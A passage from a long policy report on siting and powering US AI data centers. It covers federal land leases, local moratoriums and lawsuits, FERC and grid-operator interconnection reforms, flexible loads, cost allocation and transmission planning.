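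Local officials at Portsmouth can also still bargain over tax. In a term sheet dated November 18, Pike County (2026) proposed exempting each building from real property tax for 15 years. In return, SB Energy would pay the county, schools and other local bodies $1.5 billion if it builds all 17 planned buildings. The county is asking for public comments before signing.

The project at Paducah, another former enrichment plant, appears to have local support. In the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), Congressman Andy Barr says state and local officials strongly backed the investment. Kentucky's utility regulator must still approve the power service agreement. Amentum's position at Savannah River is less certain, since NNSA has chosen it only to negotiate a lease.

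The Department of Energy can also turn projects away itself, as it has at Oak Ridge. In October 2025 it asked for proposals for two parcels there, of 95 and 150 acres, and received several. By late August 2026 it was declining them to concentrate on leases at Portsmouth and Paducah, a department spokesman said in Pounds's *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. The spokesman gave no other reason. The two surrounding counties had adopted two-year moratoriums, but those don't apply inside the city of Oak Ridge.

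### What a federal lease removes, and what it leaves

A developer that leases federal land doesn't have to buy the site and, in most cases, doesn't need a local zoning vote. Like other developers, it must still wait for a grid connection, air permits, transformers and turbines. Former nuclear sites may also need cleanup before construction.

A lease of federal land can also add a step, because granting it is a federal action that can trigger a NEPA review. Unless a categorical exclusion applies, the tenant may avoid a county hearing but need an environmental study instead.

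Federal land saves the most time where the site has spare electrical capacity. The illustrative project from the first section would still open in month 60 without its 12 months of permits, because it would have to wait for a grid connection. Paducah and Portsmouth once enriched uranium, which took enormous amounts of power, and the Energy Department cites existing transmission capacity as one of Paducah's advantages. Portsmouth's first 800 MW can open in 2028 because it will draw mainly on the existing grid.

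**Military bases.** Trump's order also directs the Secretary of Defense to identify suitable land on bases and lease it competitively. The military usually leases land under a law that covers land it doesn't currently need and requires at least fair market value. The tenant can pay partly in kind, for example by providing utility services to the base, so a developer with its own power plant could supply electricity as part of the rent. In October 2025, the Air Force invited proposals for about 3,100 acres at five bases. The White House also made these leases subject to security and the protection of forces on the base.

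### How many projects opposition has stopped

Published counts differ mainly in whether they include delays. Data Center Watch, a research project of the security company 10a Labs, found that local opposition blocked $18 billion of US projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. For the following three months, it counted $98 billion blocked or delayed. It uses public records and news reports and adds up the full announced investment in each affected project, so a $10 billion campus that opens six months late adds as much to the total as one that never opens.

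Heatmap used a narrower test, counting only projects that developers canceled after local opposition. It found at least 25 in 2025, about four times as many as in 2024, with at least 4.7 GW of planned demand. The gigawatt figure is easier to compare with the country's power use, but some of these projects might have failed anyway for lack of money, tenants or electricity.

On November 3, 2026, voters sided with limiting data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Ballotpedia figures cited in *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026). They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped data centers. Such measures reach the ballot mostly where a dispute is already under way, so the results don't show how the average county would vote.

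### Residents' reasons and developers' replies

In Trenton, Ohio, the local activist Lorie Blankenship accused officials of hiding details of a planned data center and ignoring concerns about noise, water and air pollution. Opponents elsewhere often worry that grid upgrades will raise their electricity bills.

OpenAI's plans for Pike County address several of these points. The company says SB Energy will pay the full cost of grid upgrades and new lines. The cooling system will recirculate its water, so OpenAI expects the site to use about as much water as an office building with a similar number of people once the system is filled. OpenAI and SB Energy have each promised $40 million for the community. The plans address water use and electricity bills better than air quality, since the campus depends on more than 9 GW of new gas plants.

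Developers also point to jobs and tax revenue. Most of the jobs are temporary. At Paducah, the Energy Department expects 8,000 construction jobs but only 600 permanent ones, or about $167 million of investment per permanent job. Tax revenue is often the larger benefit, though communities may agree to give up part of it to attract the project.

### Moratoriums and the lawsuits against them

A moratorium stops new applications or approvals for a fixed time, usually while officials write permanent rules. Most moratoriums adopted in 2026 are local. Those in Anderson and Roane counties in Tennessee last two years, while those in Chatham County in North Carolina and Logan County in Illinois last one year. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium in April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it.

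Logan County's board approved a moratorium on data centers in May, but by early July the state's attorney, the county's chief legal officer, had declared it invalid. That put the board back on track to consider a $5 billion project by the company Hut 8 (Olsen, 2026, *Data center moratorium declared invalid*).

Developers have sued over other moratoriums. Their main constitutional complaint, according to Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process*, is that local governments denied them due process by aiming new bans at particular projects. Other developers argue that officials exceeded their powers under state law or violated equal protection, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*.

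Precedent makes a general legal challenge to these bans difficult. The Supreme Court has let local governments separate industry from homes since 1926. In 2002, it held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe didn't automatically entitle landowners to compensation. To win a due process claim, a developer normally has to show that it already had a property right, such as a valid permit, and not just the hope of getting one.

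Trenton changed its zoning in 2025 to allow data centers and gave the developer Prologis a zoning certificate that December. On November 3, 2026, about 80 percent of voters supported a ban on data centers above 25 MW. Prologis plans one of 250 MW and says it has already spent more than $42 million. It sued nine days after the vote, arguing that the ban can't cancel approvals it had relied on. The city says it will defend against the lawsuit.

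Courts have ruled both for and against developers in earlier cases. A North Carolina judge exempted a developer from Chatham County's moratorium because it had already spent $11 million planning a 750 MW site for cryptocurrency mining (Law360, *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*). A federal judge in Tennessee dismissed another developer's suit, partly because its claims about its property interest were inconsistent, though the developer may file again (Law360, *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*). There were two new suits in August. Developers of a 100 MW project sued Gibraltar, Michigan, over its moratorium (Allnutt, 2026, *Gibraltar faces data center developer lawsuit after city passes moratorium*), and DeKalb County, Georgia, faces a $30 million suit (WSB-TV, 2026, *$30M lawsuit claims DeKalb leaders approved building data center, then issued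 moratorium*).

Some local governments avoid the dispute by applying new rules only to new applications. In Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, the planning commission approved a data center 5 to 0 in November, a month after the city tightened its zoning, because the developers had applied under the old rules. If courts follow the same principle, bans will block projects that haven't yet applied but stop few that are far along.

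### Can Washington override a local refusal?

No current federal law lets an agency approve a data center on private land after a county has rejected it. An executive order alone can't give an agency that power, but Congress probably could, because it can regulate interstate commerce. Congress already lets FERC decide the route of interstate gas pipelines, and a 1996 law stops local governments from using zoning to shut out cell phone service altogether.

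The Trump administration hasn't asked Congress to override local zoning of data centers. In December 2025, Trump ordered advisers to draft a law overriding many state AI laws, but told them to exempt rules on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. The legislative framework that the White House published in March 2026 also left zoning for AI infrastructure to the states. BAAJA, the new permitting law, doesn't change local zoning powers.

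The administration is using federal land for data centers partly to overcome local opposition, according to a press report summarized in SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026). The clearest attempt so far is the Townsite data center near Las Vegas. After Boulder City refused to have the project on city land, the developer turned to a plot of federal land that, according to Heatmap, is technically within the city's limits.

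In June 2026, the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), the Interior Department agency that runs most federal land in the West, approved the Townsite Data Center on 88.5 acres. The BLM's *Approved Decision of Townsite Data Center* describes the approval as consistent with Trump's order. The facility would use 167 MW, according to the Center for Western Priorities' *data center doug wants to manufacture intelligence on your public lands* (2026), a conservation group's critique of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum. The BLM moved quickly by amending a 2023 permit for a solar farm. It held no public comment period or town hall meeting, according to *Developers Now Targeting Public Lands To Build Huge AI Data Centers* (Meadows, 2026).

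That shortcut became the project's main legal weakness. Environmental groups and residents appealed, and on September 1 the Interior Department's appeals board halted construction before it began. The board found that the appellants were likely to show that BLM should have carried out an environmental review of the data center itself, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Appeal Halts Public Lands Data Center in Nevada Before Construction Begins* (2026). BLM then asked to withdraw the approval and reconsider it. In early December, KGTV's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules* (2026) still described the project as a proposal under scrutiny.

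A new review could fix that problem without settling whether BLM used the right kind of permit. BLM granted a right-of-way under a 1976 law that lists uses such as pipelines, roads and power lines. Data centers aren't on the list, so the agency would probably have to rely on a clause covering other facilities "in the public interest". In *Is the Trump administration illegally authorizing data centers on public land?*, Groetzinger (2026) argues that a private server building doesn't fit that clause and that BLM should use leases, as it does for marinas. Groetzinger works for the Center for Western Priorities, which opposes the approval, and no court has ruled on the question. The answer matters beyond Nevada because BLM has at least 16 more data center proposals, including one for 3,700 acres near Twin Falls, Idaho.

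Washington can therefore override a city's refusal on federal land in principle, but it hasn't yet got a data center built that way.

### Where local consent has become the limit

Local consent is the main limit on new data centers in some places. Boulder City is the strongest example, because Townsite would use the existing electricity supply and the need for local approval stopped it. If Trenton's ban survives in court, the city will not get a large new AI data center even if power and chips are available.

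The evidence doesn't yet show this for the country as a whole. The 4.7 GW in Heatmap's count for 2025 equals about 7 percent of the 64.4 GW of grid power that US data centers used that year. If only a quarter of that planned demand would have materialized, as the Uptime Institute expects for large proposals generally, the real loss was closer to 1.2 GW. Many developers can also move to a county that wants the tax revenue. But the 2026 ballot results suggest that fewer counties are willing to host data centers, a change too recent to appear in the 2025 figures.

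Moving a data center project can also delay it, because a grid connection belongs to a particular site. A developer who loses a zoning vote a year into the project may have to request a new connection elsewhere. With the 60-month connection from the earlier example, the data center would then open in month 72 instead of month 60. A refusal causes the most delay at a site that already has power, because few other sites can open as soon.

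## Connecting data centers to the grid

Developers value sites that already have power because a new grid connection often takes longer to complete than the data center itself. Since October 2025, the federal government has pushed grid operators to connect large customers faster. Most of the resulting rules shorten engineering studies or let a data center start operating before the grid can serve it at every hour. They don't add the power lines and plants that many sites are waiting for.

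### From request to connection

Data centers and power plants go through similar steps but usually apply to different organizations. The table shows the normal process in areas with a regional grid operator, which runs the transmission system and power market for many utilities.

| Step | Data center | Power plant |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The developer gives the local utility a site, a peak load and a schedule for reaching it | The developer gives the regional operator a site, a size and proof of control over the land |
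| System study | The utility checks whether its lines can carry the power, and the regional operator reviews the effect on the wider grid | The operator studies a group of plants together to see which lines they would overload |
| Upgrade costs | The utility estimates the cost of a substation and any work farther away | The operator divides the cost of shared upgrades among the plants that need them |
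| Agreement | The developer signs a service contract, often with security and minimum payments | The developer signs an interconnection agreement with the operator and the owner of the lines |
| Construction | The utility builds the substation and lines, often in stages | The line owner builds the upgrades while the developer builds the plant |

For the system study, engineers add the project to a computer model of the grid and simulate difficult hours, such as a hot summer afternoon. In the model, they then switch off one line, transformer or power plant at a time, because the grid has to keep working after any single failure. If losing one line would overload another, the second line needs an upgrade before the project can have full service. A data center next to a substation may therefore have to wait for work many miles away.

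### Why one withdrawal delays other projects

In a hypothetical example, four power plants need the same $120 million line upgrade, so each owes $30 million. If one developer withdraws, the others owe $40 million each. If that makes a second project unprofitable and it withdraws too, the last two owe $60 million each, unless the smaller group no longer needs the upgrade. The operator has to run the model again to find out, and the new result may cause another withdrawal.

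Grid operators used to study proposed power plants one by one in order of application, so a withdrawal near the front could change the results for every plant behind it. PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to parts of Illinois, began switching to studying them in groups in July 2023, giving priority to projects that are ready to build. The process is still slow. According to FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2026), PJM opened a new group in April 2026 and expected to finish agreements for the previous one in February 2027.

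The nuclear company Oklo said that missing a group would delay a 750 MW project in Virginia by at least 18 months (Howland, *FERC rejects Oklo complaint seeking to reinstate project*, 2026). In June 2026, the trade group Advanced Energy United said grid operators had made significant progress on reform but found no evidence yet that they were processing requests faster (Howland, *Grid operators making ‘significant progress’ on generator interconnection reform*, 2026).

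### How many requests are real

Requesting a grid connection costs little compared with what the connection is worth, so developers often apply in several places but build in only one. The figures below measure different things, and they overlap because Dominion and AEP Ohio are both part of PJM.

| Area | What the figure counts | Size |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT, the main Texas grid | Large loads asking to connect, November 2025 | About 226 GW |
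| Dominion, mainly in Virginia | Data centers at some stage of contracting, September 2025 | About 47 GW |
| AEP Ohio | Data center requests before and after new payment rules in 2025 | 30 GW, then 13 GW |
| PJM | Projected growth in data center demand, 2025 to 2030 | Up to about 30 GW |
| MISO, in the Midwest and part of the South | Power plants and storage in study groups, November 2026 | About 125 GW |

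The Texas requests add up to more than twice the highest demand ever recorded on the state's grid, so developers will certainly not build every project. Many proposed power plants also go unbuilt. *Queued Up* (2025), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, found that only 13 percent of the generating capacity in connection requests filed between 2000 and 2019 was operating by the end of 2024.

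Requiring a financial commitment can help show which data center requests are serious. In July 2025, Ohio regulators required large new data centers served by AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve for up to 12 years, whether or not they use it. Requests then fell by more than half, to 13 GW. The remaining projects aren't certain either, but their developers were willing to accept that cost.

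PJM doesn't have a queue for large loads and depends on utilities to report expected demand. For its 2027 forecast, it asked utilities to report each project's contract status and to ask customers about duplicate requests, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026). Projects expected in the next few years need a firm commitment, such as a service contract, while PJM treats later projects as less certain.

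Real projects can face long waits too. In 2024, Dominion said the largest new data centers might need up to seven years to connect. In MISO, study groups were going to miss their schedules until November 2026, when FERC approved rules to speed up studies of older requests (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process*).

### What FERC and the states control

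Under the Federal Power Act of 1935, FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, while states regulate retail sales, local distribution and the construction of power plants. A data center buys its power at retail, but a very large one may connect directly to interstate transmission lines and require upgrades that customers elsewhere help pay for. FERC historically left such connections to states and utilities.

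A grid operator's rules can change in two ways. Under section 205 of the Federal Power Act, the operator proposes a change, and FERC must accept it if it is just and reasonable, even if a better one exists. Under section 206, FERC can impose a new rule, but it first has to find that the existing one is unjust, unreasonable or discriminatory. FERC has little authority over ERCOT because the Texas grid has few links to the rest of the country.

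### From one national rule to six regional orders

On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to write a national rule for connecting loads of 20 MW or more. He proposed 14 principles, including standard studies and deposits, joint applications for a data center and its power plant, and a requirement that large loads pay the full cost of their grid upgrades. Comments on the plan ran to more than 3,500 pages, and the plan raised serious doubts about FERC's authority, according to *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*, an analysis by the law firm Foley.

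FERC first dealt with a narrower problem in PJM. On December 18, 2025, it ordered the grid operator to write clear rules for co-location, in which a data center sits next to a power plant that serves it. PJM had let customers subtract on-site generation from their load and pay transmission charges only on the rest. This worked for small generators, but a data center whose plant fails can suddenly draw hundreds of megawatts from the grid. FERC later accepted a 50 MW limit on this subtraction, not counting backup power, according to the National Law Review.

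The December order also created three services for co-located data centers:

| Service | What the grid provides |
|---|---|
| Interim non-firm service | Power when it is available, until the upgrades for full service are finished |
| Firm contract demand | Guaranteed power up to a limit the customer chooses, with no obligation to supply more |
| Non-firm contract demand | Power only when the grid has capacity to spare |

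A 500 MW data center with 400 MW of its own generation could reserve 100 MW of firm contract demand. If its plant failed, PJM would have to supply only the 100 MW, and automatic equipment would have to keep the data center's draw from the grid within that limit. Customers on non-firm contract demand pay no charge for generation capacity, because PJM doesn't have to plan power plants for them, according to Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*.

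On June 18, 2026, FERC answered Wright's broader request with six separate orders instead of a national rule. They went to PJM, MISO, the Southwest Power Pool (SPP) on the Great Plains, and the operators in California, New York and New England. FERC made a preliminary finding that their rules appeared unjust and unreasonable, and told each operator to defend its rules or propose changes. The orders cover five topics:

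- application, study and operating rules for large loads
- the cost of grid upgrades, with a standard agreement for recovering it
- rates and terms for co-located loads
- new services for loads that can limit their use of the grid
- studies of power plants that serve nearby loads

PJM and SPP each received a shorter list because they had already changed some of their rules. FERC proposed to define a large load as a single commercial or industrial site that has a peak demand of at least 50 MW, connects at 69 kV or more, and is not co-located with a power plant, according to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026).

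The orders didn't change any rules by themselves, and they don't apply to Texas or to large parts of the Southeast and West that have no regional operator. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) describes the orders as less than the administration wanted. But FERC Commissioner David LaCerte warned that the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to find them (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

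### PJM's rejected plan

To deal with a shortage of power plants, PJM had proposed letting new data centers connect without bringing new generation, but cutting their power first when supplies ran short. FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9, 2026, because it intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026). The decision leaves the question largely to the states, as SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026) notes.

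PJM's independent market monitor had wanted a stricter rule that would hold large loads in a queue, off the grid, until enough generation and transmission was ready to serve them. FERC also denied the monitor's complaint, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies IMM Complaint*. Neither proposal is in force, so PJM still has no general rule that makes a data center wait for new generation or accept power cuts before other customers.

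### The November filings

All six grid operators proposed changes between November 13 and 19, 2026, according to the investment newsletter *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (Gayed, 2026). Four, including PJM, filed on November 16.

PJM wants to study power plants and large loads in a single process that takes one year instead of two. Developers would learn their likely costs in an early screening round, and they would have to prove their readiness earlier than they do now. PJM asked FERC to decide within 120 days, or by about mid-March 2027, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026).

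The plan would also open the three co-location services to other large loads. Gayed reports that customers would have to cut demand within five minutes of an order. One failure would suspend the service for 120 days, and a second would end it. A data center could meet the deadline by slowing its chips or switching to batteries, but a backup generator that takes ten minutes to start wouldn't be enough on its own.

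John Miller of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, which represents large corporate power buyers, argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (2026) that PJM's plan to combine the two groups would create a "mega queue" and slow both. This is a real risk, since a data center's withdrawal could then change the results for power plants as well. Whether the plan works will depend on how many weak projects drop out in the screening round, before the detailed study starts.

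Other operators proposed to cut non-firm loads whenever the wholesale price of power passes a set level. Gayed gives triggers of $25 per megawatt-hour in SPP, $100 in MISO, $200 in New York and $250 in New England. Wholesale prices often exceed $25, so SPP's trigger could lead to frequent cuts for a data center, while prices usually exceed $250 only during cold snaps, heat waves and equipment failures. New England's new process would start on June 1, 2027, according to Headwaters Wire's *ISO New England files FERC proposal for large loads like data centers* (2026).

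PJM also asked for rules to keep data centers connected during brief faults on the grid. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused about 1,500 MW of data center load to switch to backup power almost at once. The sudden drop left the grid with too much power and pushed up its voltage. These rules would protect the grid but wouldn't help any data center open sooner.

### Faster routes in SPP, PJM and Texas

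SPP has gone furthest among the operators that FERC regulates. In January 2026, FERC accepted SPP's process designed to support a decision on a large load within 90 days. It also accepted a faster route for power plants that serve a large load no more than two substations away. SPP limits the plant's output to the load's forecast demand in each hour, so engineers don't have to study the effects of the plant sending a large surplus across the grid.

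In June, FERC approved a non-firm service that lets a large load in SPP start before its grid upgrades are finished and continue for up to seven years. The two measures have very different effects on the first section's illustrative project, which opened in month 60. If the 90-day study replaced all 24 months of study and agreement, the connection would be ready in month 39. The data center would then have to wait for the new power plant and would open in month 42.

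Non-firm service, which requires a data center to cut its demand when the grid is strained, could save more time because it uses spare capacity on existing lines and at existing power plants. If the site's own substation took 18 months to build, power would arrive in month 21, and the opening date would then depend on the building, which takes 35 months. The saving disappears where the grid has little spare capacity for most of the year.

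PJM's expedited track is only for power plants. PJM can accept up to ten requests a year through the end of 2027, each for at least 250 MW of new capacity that can operate within three years. The developer must control the whole site, have a commitment of support from the state, and deposit $500,000 for the study plus $15,000 per megawatt. PJM expects to sign an agreement about ten months after a complete request.

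The 250 MW is accredited capacity, the amount PJM counts on when supplies are tight. A gas plant accredited at 75 percent of its full output would need to be at least 333 MW. Solar and wind farms have much lower ratings, so few can qualify. However, FERC noted that PJM's existing requests included at least four batteries that were large enough and had four hours of storage.

PJM's capacity auction for 2027/28 fell 6.6 GW short of its reliability requirement, and twenty plants of the minimum size would add only 5 GW. Larger plants could close the gap, but Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro and others told FERC that ten projects a year were too few. FERC replied that it only had to decide whether the plan was reasonable, not whether it was the best available.

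Texas Governor Greg Abbott signed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025. The law directs the state's utility commission to set connection standards for loads of 75 MW or more. Developers must pay at least $100,000 for the connection study, show that they control the site, and disclose any similar request elsewhere in Texas. These conditions make speculative requests more expensive, although $100,000 is little for a company planning a billion-dollar campus.

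The law also lets ERCOT respond to a grid emergency by cutting power to large loads that connect after 2025 or ordering them to use their backup generators. The state commission must review new arrangements that place a large load beside an existing power plant. Texas can impose mandatory cuts because states have authority over retail customers. When PJM proposed to cut power to some data centers before other customers, FERC objected partly because that authority belongs to the states.

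### How much load flexible data centers could add

Grids are built to meet extreme demand that lasts only a few hours a year, so they have spare capacity most of the time. A data center that draws less power from the grid during those hours could use this capacity without requiring as many new power plants and power lines. It could pause work such as AI training, move it to another region, or run on batteries or backup generators.

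Norris, Profeta and colleagues at Duke University estimated the potential in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025). They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 areas that account for about 95 percent of US peak demand. For each area, they treated the highest summer and winter demand as a ceiling that the existing system could serve. They then added a constant new load to every hour and counted anything above the ceiling as power that the new load would have to give up:

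curtailment rate = energy the new load gives up ÷ energy it would use at full power all year

They raised the new load until this rate reached a chosen limit.

| Curtailment rate | New load in the US | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

A curtailment rate of 0.5 percent is equivalent to losing all power for 44 hours a year. Because the cuts are spread over 177 hours, the new loads would give up about a quarter of their demand in an average hour of curtailment, though much more in some hours.

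The Berkeley Lab forecast described earlier implies that the average draw of US data centers will rise by about 52 GW between 2024 and 2030, less than the lowest estimate of spare capacity in the table. But the spare capacity isn't always where developers want to build. At a rate of 0.5 percent, the Duke researchers found room for 18 GW in PJM, where data center demand may grow by up to 30 GW by 2030.

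Critics point out that the calculation doesn't model transmission lines. A region may have spare power plants while the one line into a data center cluster is full. The method also assumes that the system can serve its seasonal peak at any time in that season, even though plant owners schedule maintenance for mild months. A PJM official said in October 2026 that data centers' nearly constant demand makes reliability harder to maintain in spring and fall, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference* (2026). The Duke researchers call their result a first-order estimate. It is better read as an upper limit than as capacity a utility could promise to customers.

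*Flexible Data Centers* (2025), a later study by researchers from Camus Energy, encoord and Princeton University, addressed part of the transmission problem. It modeled individual sites in PJM and estimated that flexible data centers could connect three to five years sooner.

Early trials have shown that the computing itself can be flexible. In a May 2025 trial in Phoenix, Emerald AI and its partners cut the power use of a 256-chip cluster by 25 percent for three hours while keeping its work within agreed performance limits. That is close to the average cut in the Duke study, but the cluster probably used less than 1 MW. In August 2025, Google signed agreements with the utilities Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority to reduce AI work when their grids are strained.

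Idle chips are expensive, so operators still have a reason to avoid cuts. But giving up 0.5 percent of a year's energy costs far less than waiting another year to open. Flexibility therefore appeals most to developers who get an earlier connection in return, and much less to those who already have firm service.

### Who pays for the connection

If a utility builds a $200 million substation for a data center that never opens, other customers may have to pay for it. Upfront security protects those customers because the developer provides cash or a bank guarantee that the utility can keep if the project fails. Minimum payments protect them after the connection is built. Under AEP Ohio's rule, a data center that reserves 100 MW and uses 50 MW pays for at least 85 MW.

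Some utilities have negotiated these protections one customer at a time. FERC approved an agreement between Amazon and the Philadelphia utility PECO in November 2025, and five between Commonwealth Edison and developers in Illinois in March 2026. Orrick reports that such contracts often require customers to post security for ten years of expected costs and to pay fees if they end the contract early. Commissioner Judy Chang warned that individual deals might not protect other customers well enough, so the June orders propose a standard agreement.

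The November filings propose different payment rules. MISO proposed a nonrefundable $250,000 application fee and would make customers pay for their upgrades even if they never build the site. SPP would limit the region's contribution to the lower of $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, according to Gayed. The $25 million limit is lower for any site above 50 MW, so a 500 MW campus would get at most $50,000 per megawatt. PJM would calculate the cost of the upgrades data centers require and leave states to bill the data centers. The payment rules in the new federal permitting law also apply.

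Consumer advocates from five states complained in July that FERC's order for PJM didn't settle how to divide the cost of network upgrades, according to Howland's *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (2026). PJM's proposal gives states better information, but the result will still depend on whether each state is willing to act.

**Capacity prices.** Generation costs are harder to assign to one customer. PJM holds auctions, normally about three years ahead, in which power plants promise to be available in a given year. Utilities pass the cost on to customers. The price rose from $29 per megawatt-day for 2024/25 to $270 the following year, and reached the cap of $333 for 2027/28. Expected data center demand was a major cause of the increase, and households pay the higher price too.

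At $333, capacity for a 100 MW data center costs about $12 million a year, a small fraction of what a year's delay would cost in the financial model described earlier. High capacity prices are therefore unlikely to persuade many AI companies to wait, though the prices hurt other customers. In April 2026, FERC extended the cap and a matching price floor, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026). The cap limits bills but reduces the reward for building new power plants.

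PJM planned a separate purchase of new supply to cover the shortfall. It intended to start taking offers on September 30, 2026, but postponed the purchase after FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay (Howland, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*, 2026). The Energy Department then suggested that PJM track which data center projects open, shrink or fail, so that it could charge the right customers (Howland, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*, 2026).

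Howland's *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026) reports that by November, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said the purchase might be as small as 630 MW, down from an original target of 6,800 MW, because utilities had lowered their forecasts of large loads. The difference of more than 6 GW is larger than the combined minimum output of the 20 plants that PJM's expedited track can accept. Better forecasts can save customers from paying for plants they don't need, but a forecast that is too low would leave the region short of power.

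### The limits of a faster connection

Speeding up grid connection studies doesn't increase the supply of electricity. PJM says that generation and transmission aren't being added fast enough to match new demand, and that the speed of its studies is what its planners can influence. A data center with firm service adds to the peak demand that power plants must meet, so connecting it sooner can make a shortage worse.

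A gas plant that gets a faster grid review can still have to wait for turbines. In 2025, PJM chose 51 projects, totaling 11.8 GW, for a fast-track review, including a $2 billion gas plant by Advanced Power Services. The company later asked to change the project because of a backlog in gas turbine orders (Howland, *PJM opposes waiver for $2B gas-fired plant in fast-track interconnection review*, 2026). FERC refused in July 2026 because an exception could harm other developers (Howland, *FERC denies waiver for $2B gas-fired plant in PJM’s fast-track review*, 2026).

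The new rules could also be challenged in court. Van Ness Feldman's *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration*, another law firm's analysis, calls the June orders one of FERC's most explicit statements of its authority over transmission service for large loads. A state could argue that FERC is in practice regulating a retail customer. FERC has reduced this risk by addressing transmission service, leaving retail sales to the states and inviting operators to propose their own changes. But since 2024, federal judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. The first major challenges are likely to follow FERC's final decisions on the November filings, so developers may have to sign contracts in 2027 before they know whether courts will uphold the rules.

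The schedule leaves little time before 2030. If FERC approves PJM's plan in March 2027 and the first one-year study starts that summer, developers will get results in the summer of 2028. A project that then needs 36 months of work on lines and a substation will get full service in the summer of 2031. A data center that accepts non-firm service could start in 2030 or earlier if its own substation is ready and the region has enough spare power in most hours.

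## Building new transmission lines

A faster connection study does little for a data center if the lines into its region are already full. The region then needs new lines or upgrades that let existing ones carry more power. Major new lines often take close to ten years to complete, so nearly all those that can open by the end of 2030 are already well into planning or construction. Upgrades can be ready much sooner.

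### Why spare power may not reach a data center

Current heats a line's wires and makes them sag toward trees and the ground, so each line can safely carry only so much. Operators also hold some capacity back in case another line fails. Long lines often reach a voltage or stability limit before their wires get too hot.

Electricity also spreads over every available path, and more of it takes the path with lower impedance, or opposition to alternating current. Suppose two lines, each rated at 400 MW, run from a region with idle power plants to a region full of data centers. If the first line has half the impedance of the second, it carries two-thirds of the flow. It reaches its limit when the total is 600 MW, so the operator can't send any more, even though the second line is carrying only 200 MW. Because of this limit, known as congestion, more expensive plants near the data centers have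 to run instead.

Transmission congestion cost about $12 billion nationwide in 2024, according to a draft of the Department of Energy's *National Transmission Needs Study* (2026). Some of the largest price differences are between the three main US grids, the eastern, western and Texas grids. From 2012 to 2023, wholesale prices in Texas differed from those in neighboring regions by an average of $31 to $48 per megawatt-hour. But companies finished an average of 9,400 circuit-miles of line a year between 2016 and 2024, and only about 150 of those were on lines that crossed from one region to another.

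Part of the reason is that electricity demand barely grew for about 25 years, so the industry "got out of practice" at building, as the consultant Rob Gramlich put it in Osmonbekov (2026), *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*.

### The stages of a major line

| Stage | What has to happen | Time on an actual project |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Engineers forecast demand and compare possible lines | 22 months for the Permian Basin plan in Texas |
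| Cost sharing | States and utilities agree on which customers pay | At least a year of dispute over a $21.8 billion Midwestern plan |
| State approval | Each state on the route decides whether it needs the line and where it may run | 19 months in Maine for New England Clean Energy Connect |
| Federal review | Agencies study the effects of crossing federal land or a border | 42 months for the same line |
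| Land rights | The builder buys easements or takes them through the courts | Nearly 3 years between Oregon's approval of the Boardman to Hemingway line and the start of work, including surveys and other permits |
| Construction | Crews build foundations, towers and substations, then string the wires | About 39 months of work on New England Clean Energy Connect, plus a 20-month halt |

The stages of a transmission project overlap, so adding their durations would overstate the total. New England Clean Energy Connect, which brings 1,200 MW from Québec, took about eight and a half years from its first applications in 2017 to its opening in January 2026. Work stopped after Maine voters rejected the line in a referendum and resumed only after the developer won in court.

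Other lines have taken longer. The Midwestern grid operator MISO approved the 102-mile Cardinal-Hickory Creek line in 2011, and it opened in 2024 after lawsuits over its route through a wildlife refuge. SunZia, which runs from New Mexico to Arizona, took about 15 years to go from its first federal application to final federal approval, partly because the developer had to change the route.

### Long-term planning under Order 1920

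FERC issued Order 1920 in May 2024 because it found that most lines came from utilities planning separately or from requests to connect individual power plants. The rule requires transmission providers to plan together at least 20 years ahead, using three or more scenarios of future supply and demand. They must measure seven benefits of each proposed line, such as lower congestion and fewer outages. States get six months, or up to twelve if they ask, to negotiate how to share the costs.

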